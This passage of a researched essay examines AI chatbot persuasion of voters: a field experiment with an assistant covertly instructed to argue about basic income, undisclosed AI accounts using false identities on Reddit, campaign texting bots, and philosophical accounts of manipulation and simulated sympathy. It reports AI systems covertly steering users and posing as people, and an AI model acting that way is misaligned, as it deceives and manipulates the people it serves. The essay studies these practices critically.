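A campaign's chatbot can't persuade a voter who closes the chat or never opens it. Most experiments so far avoided this problem by paying people to talk to the chatbot. In an election, a message's overall effect on opinion is the share of people it reaches multiplied by how far it moves them on average.

Suppose the city in the rent case has 200,000 voters. A television advertisement reaches 80 percent of them and wins a net 2 votes for every 1,000 people who see it, or 320 votes. The chatbot wins 5 votes for every 100 people who talk to it, which makes it 25 times as persuasive per person. But if only 1 percent of voters talk to it, it wins 100 votes. Survey experiments estimate the chatbot's effect on people who talk to it, but not how many people would talk to it outside the experiment.

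### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

One way around the problem is to put the persuasion inside a chatbot that people already use for other things. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Those claims were easy to notice, but a company could steer its chatbot more subtly. Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to test how much effect that would have.

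Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined a platform built for the study that worked much like ChatGPT. For four weeks, participants were paid to use it for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would know and trust it before the arguments about universal basic income began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

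| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argues against the person's view of basic income when the subject fits | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | One openly persuasive conversation about basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

The stealth assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. In those conversations it could mention basic income in passing, at most once, and add a sentence or two for or against it. A supporter of basic income who asked for help with a household budget might get the budget, followed by a remark that a guaranteed payment to everyone would be very expensive. A second model checked whether each mention looked natural. If it classified a mention in the last paragraph of a reply as forced, the platform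 deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

The team chose basic income to give stealth persuasion a good chance. Many Americans have no firm view of it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is easy to bring up when someone mentions work or money. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered a mention of it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and a set of suggested conversation topics, and by the end 60 percent of the stealth group had encountered one. The assistant still raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of that group's conversations.

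Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the assistant's side, compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. The stealth effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and it is statistically significant because the team had registered in advance that they would test for movement in one direction only. None of the seven weekly surveys during that period detected an effect.

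### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the stealth assistant, including people it never tried to persuade. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the assignment affected attitudes only through those conversations, then dividing by that share gives the effect on the people who had them:

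0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, calculated from unrounded figures, which is still less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. If the stealth conversations had been as persuasive as the overt one, the average for the whole group would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), more than five times what the researchers found. Limited exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the rest of the gap arose because the stealth conversations were less persuasive.

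Timing may explain part of that weakness. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas a stealth remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a suitable opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about, but fading seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

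The arguments were also short. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. A person who wants a budget has little reason to dwell on an aside about government payments, and probably won't raise an objection for the assistant to answer. There is also no sign that repeated asides had a larger effect. The researchers ranked participants by how many openings their earlier conversations would have offered. The top third later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

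Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In an earlier test on the same platform, the assistant had a hidden instruction either to defend social media's effect on mental health or to give a balanced account, and participants had an incentive to discuss the subject. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and too small to detect after nine. A hidden instruction can evidently persuade people when they spend a conversation on the topic, but in ordinary use people rarely have such conversations about a policy the company has chosen.

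### What users noticed

The stealth assistant was restrained, but people still noticed its persuasion a little. Compared with the control group, they agreed slightly more that the assistant felt biased (by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it did not fall detectably, and they sent about as many messages as other participants.

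Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would lose users. The overt chat supports part of this argument, since people noticed its persuasive intent about twelve times as strongly. The evidence that users would leave is weaker, because the researchers measured what people said they would do and paid them for every week in which they held at least ten conversations. Someone whose assistant already manages their calendar and email might be annoyed by the politics and stay anyway.

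Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the measured effect. The payments and added topics probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade than it would have in real use, and winning support for a candidate in a heated election would be harder than winning it for basic income. But the team changed only the system prompt, while a company could also train its model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources. A company could tilt answers on many subjects at once, although outside auditors would then have more chances to catch it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

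How long the stealth effect lasts is unknown. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the effect was so small.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the shortage of openings for persuasion by using r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used AI-run accounts that posed as ordinary users to reply to these posts. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account claimed to have survived a sexual assault, another to counsel people with trauma, and a third to be a Black man who disagreed with the Black Lives Matter movement.

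Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes how, for some replies, a second program searched the poster's profile for information that could make the argument more persuasive. According to a summary by VIVE, a virtual-reality company, language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model compared them in pairs, in knockout rounds, until one was left to publish. This is similar to the reward-model method in the UK experiments, except that the model choosing the reply had no record of which arguments had changed people's minds before.

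The team measured success by deltas, symbols that the original poster can award to comments that changed or significantly challenged their view. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 for every 100. According to the team's draft paper, the accounts succeeded three to six times as often as human commenters. Personalised replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent, so searching people's profiles made little difference.

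These numbers from a real forum are striking but very hard to use. The higher success rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the team left out posts that were no longer up. If people tended to delete a post when the discussion went badly, leaving those posts out would raise the rate. The comparison with humans also wasn't randomised. Human users choose which posts to answer and may write a reply in a minute, whereas each published AI reply was chosen over 15 alternatives.

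The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. For example, an account might tell a tenant on the forum who opposes rent caps that it lost its home after a 40 percent rent increase. If she awards a delta, nobody can tell whether the quality of the writing or the invented eviction persuaded her. A human who made up the same story might have persuaded her just as well.

A delta is also much weaker evidence of persuasion than a changed vote. The person who awards it has asked to be challenged, can award it when only partly persuaded, and may return to their old opinion within days.

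The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told users about it in April 2025. The secrecy caused an outcry over research ethics, and the university gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, so the full analysis may never be peer reviewed. Much of the text survives, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 of the comments for their use of identity, rhetoric and cognitive tactics. This kind of analysis can't establish which tactics worked.

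### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were openly using chatbots much like the one in the rent case. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for texting with voters. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and, in some campaigns, try to change voters' minds.

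One of the candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". Parsi adopted the chatbots anyway because the campaign cared about "making sure that people feel seen and listened to". Experiments on listening suggest that this kind of simulated empathy is more likely to improve voters' opinion of the candidate than to change their views on an issue, though that might still help a challenger whom few voters know.

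Some of the bots imitate the candidate's voice. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion sells such systems, on giving campaigns "a trained AI employee" that can answer questions about police reform or taxes. The bots also collect information for later messages. If a voter texts back about her rent, the campaign learns which leaflet to send her, even if the conversation itself doesn't influence her. Others in the political texting business told NPR that texts are a limited and annoying tool, and that AI won't improve them.

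All of this is evidence that AI is used to persuade voters, but it doesn't measure the effect on votes. To measure that, a campaign would have to randomly choose which voters receive AI texts, then survey everyone in both groups, including those who never reply to the texts. It could check turnout against public records, but not whom people voted for. Campaigns have the lists and software to do this, but they have less reason to publish the results, particularly embarrassing ones.

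### Voters who ask a chatbot for help

Some voters turn to chatbots on their own. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Other voters used chatbots to check viral claims or to look into minor races that get little news coverage.

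The attention problem largely disappears here. Johnson supplied the time, the subject and a description of his own politics. He also called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings. The voter would come away more confident without having learned much. Error is another risk. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

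The frequency of political conversations with AI is easier to estimate than their effects. Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September and published the results in October 2026. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used an earlier Anthropic dataset from April and May. Velez's team counted conversations about the midterms on their own platform.

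| Source and period | Kind of conversation | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, April and May | Politics and public record | about 0.5% |
| Claude, late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, late September | Request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |
| Claude, late September | Politics, policy or social issues in general | 5.75% |
| Velez's platform, August and September | The 2026 midterms | 0.74% |

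The rows use different categories, so they don't form a trend. A comparison between states gives better evidence that elections raise political interest. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share of Claude conversations rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percent between April and May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Most people wanted information, and only 3 percent of the political conversations in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation.

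The share of conversations about voting can differ greatly from the share of people who have them. If every chatbot user has 200 conversations in the months before an election and exactly one is about the ballot, only 0.5 percent of conversations are about the ballot, although every user has consulted the chatbot about voting. The share would also be 0.5 percent if a tenth of users each asked ten times. At 200 conversations per user, if 0.01 percent of conversations ask for a recommendation, at most 2 users in 100 asked for one. The Claude figures are therefore good evidence that few people ask outright whom to vote for, but weak evidence about how many rely on a chatbot for facts.

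They also cover only one company's users, many of whom come for help with work or school. About half of American adults use a chatbot, according to a Pew survey that NPR cites, and 42 percent of those users search for information with one. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, and its users may ask about politics more or less often.

### Shaping what chatbots find

Campaigns can try to influence these answers without running their own chatbot. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that politicians were trying to change what chatbots said about them. One method is generative engine optimization, or publishing material in a form that a chatbot is likely to find and repeat. For instance, the mayoral candidate could put up a page headed "How many homes would the rent cap cover?", with a favourable figure in the first line, and hope that a chatbot quotes it to anyone who asks.

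Johnson's conversation suggests why this might work. ChatGPT could describe Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on immigration in some detail. It had little information about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and said it had avoided assigning her standard Democratic positions without evidence. That was a careful choice, but the voter still got a fuller picture of Capito than of her opponent. In a county council race, a chatbot may find only one or two pages about a candidate, and the candidate may have written them.

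Slanted sources would reach people who had asked about the subject, unlike the asides about basic income. Velez and colleagues think this method could have larger effects than those they observed. Nobody has yet measured its effect in an election, and a chatbot might weaken that effect by drawing on several sources or naming the ones it used.

### What it costs to win a vote

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and estimate the cost of getting a voter through both. Their chatbots, which had instructions to listen actively and acknowledge emotions, were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the experiment with a follow-up, both initially raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which 5 remained about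 a month later.

The team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, to find out how much each conversation would cost. In a second round, they offered people a dollar to talk to it. They compared the results with hiring participants through Prolific, a survey company, and with showing advertisements on YouTube.

cost per voter persuaded = cost per person reached / effect on each person reached

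| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per voter persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 offer | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

News reports have repeated the headline comparison. One of them, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), gives the published range of $48 to $75. But the chatbot's advantage depends almost entirely on the third column. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer for the YouTube advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

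With the median answer, the advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its effect, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the unequal treatment, and they noticed that people who arrived through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid participants did. The newer models in their later benchmark are about 1.5 times as persuasive as advertisements on immigration and 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage, which wouldn't be enough to close the cost gap.

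The other difficulty was that few people used the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the dollar offer, 73 (0.9 percent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If each of them shifted by 5 percentage points, the chatbot would win about 44 votes for every 100,000 people who saw the advertisement. The YouTube advertisement would win about 50, even by the most pessimistic expert's estimate. Texting may change this comparison, since a campaign that already has a voter's number doesn't have to buy an advertisement to reach her. Estimating the votes won by texting would require knowing what share of voters reply to AI texts and how much the texts affect those who do.

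### The disagreement over how worried to be

Chen's team concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat through mass persuasion than existing methods, but warned that new models could quickly change this. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a more general argument for a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but calls this the easy part, arguing that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

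Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy an AI persuader that beats human experts, the results should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the advantage carries over outside the lab, but stresses that AI's persuasive abilities are poorly understood.

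The lack of evidence is a better reason to doubt large effects than small ones. If chatbots were moving voters by 10 points, polls and election results would look strange. A movement of half a point would be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error, and researchers can't read the private chats that would have caused it.

A shift of half a percentage point can decide a close election. Suppose half the voters in a state use one company's chatbot, and it quietly moves 1 percent of them from one candidate to the other. That shifts 0.5 percent of all votes and changes the margin by one percentage point, so a candidate who would have won 50.4 to 49.6 loses 49.9 to 50.1. Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

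Their result gives this scenario only limited support. They estimated a gain of one percentage point in the mock ballot on basic income, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent race. Television advertising, door-knocking and a badly timed gaffe can also swing an election that close. Campaigns can answer one another's advertisements, and if both sides send AI texts, some of the effects will cancel out. That would not happen with a chatbot that quietly favoured one side in millions of private conversations, because nobody would be answering it.

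Other writers think the focus on persuading individuals is too narrow. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main danger may be the scale, speed and coordination with which AI content can spread, and Chen's team note that flooding social media might be cheaper than conversation. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. An experiment that counts changed opinions about a policy would not detect that kind of harm.

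Simon's point about attention is convincing for the mayor's unsolicited text and the stray remark about basic income, but much less so for someone like Johnson, who spent a whole evening with a chatbot. Velez's team reply that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged voters, whose opinions are the hardest to change. That seems right in races for president or senator. But a voter can follow national politics every day and know nothing about the candidates for county council. If a chatbot is the only source she consults about them, it has no existing opinion to overcome.

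## When influence on voters counts as manipulation

Vote counts don't show whether a campaign won its votes fairly. This is hard to judge partly because philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Four of their accounts are useful for assessing a campaign chatbot, but they differ on whether several things it might do count as manipulation. Some also require a manipulator with intentions, which a chatbot may not have.

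### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, without the person being aware of it or easily able to become aware of it. Science News quotes an example from the psychologist Jacob Teeny, in which someone asks a chatbot about dinner and it remarks that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Someone thinking about food may not notice that the remark also promotes a candidate.

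Some manipulation is done openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the case of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, although she may see exactly what he is doing. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to stay hidden, a sneaky car salesman would stop being a manipulator whenever a customer saw through him. A defender of the view that manipulation must be hidden can answer that the daughter made her own decision, for a bad reason, but most people would probably still call the father manipulative.

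On Noggle's account, manipulation is an attempt to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an irrational desire or an emotion too strong for the situation. This covers a chatbot that frightens a voter with talk of eviction, even if it tells no lies and she knows that it is trying to win her vote. The difficulty is deciding whose standard determines what is faulty. The campaign manager behind the chatbot may sincerely believe that most tenants in her position lose their homes, and so think her fear would be justified. On some versions of the account he is therefore not manipulating her, while on others that depends on whether the fear really is justified.

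Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Barnhill (2016) challenges this definition, partly because people can also manipulate responses that don't call for deliberation, such as sympathy or attraction. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, accepts the point and gives the example of a girl who cries because her mother will miss the school play. Real tears are information the mother ought to consider, but faking them would be manipulation.

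Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons they have for doing so. A salesman who would say whatever sells the car is therefore manipulative even when what sells it is true and useful. Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, since parents often have to influence small children this way.

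### Whether a chatbot needs intentions

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends to influence the target covertly, and Noggle only if someone is trying to produce a faulty belief or emotion. Four of the eight related definitions in Sunstein's 2025 chapter mention intention, but they require only an intention to affect thought or action, which every campaign has. Klenk also requires an aim to influence, but not an aim to mislead.

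Suppose the mayoral campaign tells its chatbot to win support for the rent cap and adds a reward model that picks whichever draft reply should shift opinion most. Over thousands of conversations, the model keeps picking drafts that dwell on eviction. Nobody at the campaign decided to frighten tenants or wrote the replies, so it is hard to identify a manipulator if manipulation requires a plan to hide something or to cause excessive fear. On Klenk's account, the campaign is a manipulator because it set the goal and then used a selection method that scores only the effect on opinion. The reward model also comes close to literally fitting the philosopher Claudia Mills's description of a manipulator, quoted by Noggle, as someone who treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

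The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm and several ways to respond to the problem it raises. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that software can't manipulate anyone. They could also say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to careless designers. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers the possibility that people who accuse an algorithm of manipulation are really accusing the people behind it. This interpretation works well if those people planned the effect. But Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI also raises the risk of unwitting manipulation by people who mean no harm.

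Human cases suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan. The encyclopedia describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she never consciously intends to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want a result and be reckless about how one gets it.

A standard of recklessness or carelessness is also more practical to apply to campaigns. Noggle notes that dozens of people may work on a single advertisement, so it is unclear whose beliefs should count. This is even less clear with a chatbot, because the staff wrote the instructions, a company trained the model and the model generated the words. It is hard to establish what all these people believed about a sentence that none of them saw, and much easier to find out whether the campaign checked what its chatbot was telling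 frightened tenants.

### Four cases

The table applies each account to the rent example. In every case the voter knows that she is texting with the campaign's AI.

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Trickery | Bypassing deliberation | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate facts chosen to suit her | Only if the tailoring is hidden | Only if the selection misleads her | Usually not | Yes, if it chooses them purely for effect |
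| Says it knows how she feels | Usually not | Yes, if the campaign wants her to believe it | Yes, if the feeling is feigned and sways her | Yes, if it says so only because it works |
| Times its arguments to signs of stress | Yes, unless she knows | Only if it makes her feelings or choices faulty | Yes | Yes, unless the timing helps her see reasons |
| Floods her with partly false claims | Only if someone means to hide what it is doing | Yes, if the campaign wants her to believe falsehoods | Yes | Yes, if nobody cares whether they are true |

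Giving voters accurate facts is the easiest form of influence to defend. Sunstein wrote in a 2015 article that "just providing the facts" is not normally manipulation, except when the information fixes people's attention on one aspect of a situation. An accurate figure for a rent cap can still mislead a voter if the chatbot leaves out that the voter's building doesn't qualify. Voters also may not know that a chatbot is tailoring its messages to them, even after the campaign has disclosed that it uses AI.

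Oddly, the carelessness account implies that two chatbots could send a voter the same accurate message and only one would be manipulative, because it would have sent something misleading if that had been more effective. She couldn't tell the chatbots apart, and neither message would harm her. The difference would still matter to her, because next week the most effective message might be false.

The voter can see the sentence "I know how you feel", so it doesn't fit the idea of hidden influence well. It fits trickery better if the campaign hopes she will believe that somebody feels for her. Unless the model does have feelings, the sentence also resembles the girl's fake tears. It also gives her no reason to support a rent cap. The accounts disagree about what follows if the sympathy doesn't sway her, as the experiments on listening suggest it often won't. On Susser's account, no manipulation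 took place, while on Noggle's and Klenk's, the attempt is enough.

Sunstein's account explains the problem with a chatbot that times its messages to a voter's stress better than the hidden-influence account does, because the chatbot waits until she is least able to deliberate. Timing seems at first to be the strongest case for the hidden-influence account, since a phone could estimate her stress from her typing speed without her knowing. But on that account, telling her would end the manipulation, although she might be just as unable to think clearly at eleven at night with a letter from her landlord in her hand. A chatbot that used the same signals to wait until she had calmed down would be helping her deliberate.

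Trickery is harder to find in this case, because her stress may be entirely reasonable and an accurate argument about rent doesn't make it less so. The encyclopedia describes an extension of the trickery account, based on Michael Cholbi's work, that would help. Worn-down people can form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and someone who exploits this produces a faulty intention without producing a faulty belief.

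The flood of claims raises two problems, one of which is volume. In a 2025 chapter, Sunstein says it is manipulation to make things very complicated so that people can't fully understand them, even without a trick. Noggle describes a political version that Andrew Sabl calls "heresthetic overload", in which a team releases huge amounts of information and then supplies a biased way to make sense of it. A chatbot could do the same by making 25 claims about housing in nine minutes and then telling the voter that the choice is simple.

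The other problem is falsehood. Four of Sunstein's eight definitions exclude lies and deception, which he treats as separate wrongs. He contrasts liars, who must disbelieve what they say, with confabulators, people with memory disorders who unknowingly fill the gaps with falsehoods. A language model that has run out of good facts looks more like a confabulator. But a campaign that knows the most persuasive settings are also less accurate, and uses them anyway, is careless whether or not the model is lying.

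Barnhill suggests that it may be more useful to ask what makes people suspicious of a particular influence than to agree on a definition. Sunstein reproduces a version of her checklist, whose questions include whether the influence is covert, whether it plays on a weakness and whether any emotion it causes is appropriate. The checklist works well for a voter or a journalist, but a developer has more need of a definition, because different definitions lead to different remedies. Klenk (2024) makes this point in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* when calling for manipulation research to start from a suitable concept. If manipulation is hidden influence, a label might fix it, but if it is carelessness, the developer has to change what the model is rewarded for.

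### Is simulated sympathy a false basis for trust?

One objection to campaign chatbots would apply even if all their facts were accurate. When a chatbot tells a voter that it is heartbroken for her, it invites her to believe, falsely, that someone cares about her. The campaign hopes this belief will make her trust what the chatbot then says about the candidate. Gaining trust by inviting a false belief is wrong, so the campaign has wronged her. Each step of this argument is open to challenge.

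If she knows the chatbot is an AI, she may take its sympathy as a courtesy, like a recorded apology for a late train, so perhaps it doesn't invite the belief at all. But people can know that something is a machine and still react to it as a person. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generative AI lets people experience technology as if it were human, and some of ELIZA's users did so with a far simpler program. The wording also matters, because an accurate summary of her problem is true whoever writes it, while "I'm heartbroken for you" claims a feeling. The objection therefore applies strongly to the claim of feeling and very little to the summary.

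The claim that nobody cares may also be false, since the candidate may have gone into politics because of rising rents. A letter about how hard the increases are on families isn't deceitful just because a machine printed 10,000 copies, and a chatbot might also pass on someone's real concern. Noggle discusses two conditions from the political theorist Keith Dowding that help to separate the cases. The persuader's emotion has to be genuine, and it has to have the same grounds as the emotion the persuader wants to arouse. A candidate who is angry about rents because tenants are suffering meets both conditions, but one who worries only about losing tenants' votes doesn't.

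A chatbot's reply differs from the printed letter because it responds to what this voter wrote about her own life, which suggests that someone has read her message. The candidate can sincerely care about tenants in general without caring about her in particular, since the candidate doesn't know she exists. The campaign could honestly say that the candidate has heard the same thing from many tenants, if that is true.

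The argument's weakest prediction is that sympathy will win trust, since shows of shared feeling didn't detectably make people trust a chatbot more. This limits the harm, but the campaign is still at fault because trying to win trust dishonestly is wrong even when it fails. The voter might also respond to the sympathy by telling the campaign more about her life.

The obvious reply to the moral claim is that people perform sympathy too. A candidate who has greeted hundreds of voters in a day may feel nothing for the next one, and a paid canvasser may be following a script. Ordinary life depends on some of this pretence. The encyclopedia cites Sarah Buss, who argues that manipulation and deception between people are often benign and even valuable, and Shlomo Cohen, who counts many small acts that smooth over social awkwardness as manipulation. If the candidate and the canvasser do nothing wrong,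 it is hard to see why a chatbot that performs sympathy does.

One answer is to condemn both the canvasser and the chatbot, as Dowding's conditions seem to. This is consistent, but it would rule out much ordinary politeness on the doorstep. Another is to look for a difference between them. A canvasser who starts out acting can still be moved by what she hears. She may remember it and bring it up with the candidate, so a voter who trusts her is taking a reasonable chance. A chatbot can store a voter's rent increase in a database, but there may be nobody there for the voter to trust.

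Chatbots also differ from human canvassers in scale, since a campaign chatbot can hold more conversations in days than a professional canvasser holds in years. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily have to. But if a single insincere "I'm so sorry" is harmless, repeating it thousands of times doesn't obviously make it wrong. The better argument from scale is that automated sympathy may make voters doubt sincere volunteers too.

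The objection succeeds against a chatbot that claims feelings to win trust, and it is nearly as strong against a politician who fakes them. But it doesn't show that a chatbot should ignore what a voter has said about her troubles. A campaign whose chatbot stopped claiming feelings but still accurately acknowledged voters' troubles would probably lose few votes, because sympathy seems to add little to persuasion.

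### Autonomy and consent

Some objections to AI persuasion concern elections as a whole. The most common is that it undermines voters' autonomy, their ability to make decisions that reflect their own values and reasons. Susser and colleagues consider this a deeper harm of online manipulation than any money people lose by it. Noggle explains how manipulation differs from ordinary persuasion. A good argument may change someone's choice by showing her facts or helping her think about her own aims, whereas manipulation changes it without giving her good reasons. Democratic governments also claim authority on the basis of voters' consent, and consent gives them less authority when it is obtained by manipulation. Argyle, quoted in Science News, calls biased but persuasive fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

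Buss replies that a manipulated person still makes the choice. A more familiar reply is that influence is unavoidable, since any answer about a rent cap has to mention something first. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, passengers on a packed train can't help bumping into each other, and this doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

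The best reply to the autonomy objection is that chatbots can also give people better reasons, as GPT-4.1 did in correcting economic misconceptions. A voter who doesn't have time to read council minutes can ask a chatbot what is in them and to explain whatever she doesn't understand. If the answers are accurate and balanced, she has more control over her vote. The objection therefore applies to hidden aims, false claims and the exploitation of distress, but not to AI persuasion in general.

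Reduced prejudice is another benefit, and it raises the question of whether a good result can justify manipulation. Many philosophers think manipulation is a wrong that other considerations can outweigh. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even then, an honest method would be better if it worked as well. The chatbot that reduced prejudice towards undocumented immigrants seems to have done it partly with a concrete story. If such a story is true and the listener knows why she is hearing it, telling it may not be manipulative at all. The simulated personal stories that another chatbot could use to argue for transgender rights are harder to defend. Campaigns also generally believe their cause is good, so a rule that allowed manipulation for good causes would restrain very few of them.

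### Who controls the persuaders

Richer campaigns might be able to buy more persuasive AI, but persuasive AI already seems cheap enough for a candidate who can't afford television or paid canvassers. Campaigns must also pay to reach people, however, and a wealthy campaign can reach many more. Cheap AI may help poor campaigns more than rich ones and still leave the rich ones with an advantage.

Voters also differ in how well they can protect themselves. Science News reports research by Jillian Fisher suggesting that people who know more about how AI models work are less easily persuaded by them. The encyclopedia adds that financial and emotional desperation may leave people more open to manipulative pressure. A tenant who can't sleep for worry and has never used a chatbot could be at a disadvantage on both counts. But she might also gain the most from free, accurate advice about her rent,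 and keeping chatbots away from her could deny her that help.

Control by a few companies is a different worry, because a company can influence an election without running for office. It could slant the answers that millions of people get from an assistant they trust for other things. There are good reasons not to panic, since newspapers have long had powerful owners with political views, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved opinions on basic income. Users can also switch to a rival, but they won't do so over a slant they don't notice, and rivals can't rebut answers they never see. The hidden-influence account describes this danger best, despite its problems with guilt trips.

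Private answers could also weaken public argument. Suppose the mayoral campaign tells the tenant that the cap will keep her in her flat, and tells her landlord that the exemptions will protect his income. Both statements could be true. But her neighbours and his tenants' association never hear what he was told, so they can't challenge it, and the tenant and landlord may vote for the same candidate while expecting different policies. This would make it harder for voters to argue over the same proposals, as an election is supposed to let them do.

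Canvassers and direct mail have always told different voters different things, so the problem isn't new. Chatbots might improve public argument, since a respectful one made people warmer towards their opponents and more willing to talk to them. They could also explain the landlord's case to the tenant, if she asked or if the campaign chose to have them do so. But the other side can't hear what a chatbot says in a private conversation, so it can't answer. A campaign could make up for much of this by publishing its chatbot's instructions and the main arguments it gives to each group. The campaign would lose the freedom to promise incompatible things to different groups, but little else, because tailoring adds so little to persuasion.

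## Laws and company rules on AI persuasion in politics

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans political campaigns from using chatbots to persuade voters. EU law restricts some methods, especially the use of personal data. US law mostly regulates phone calls and a few kinds of deception, and the Constitution protects much of the rest. AI companies also have their own rules, some of which are stricter than the law.

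### Manipulative techniques

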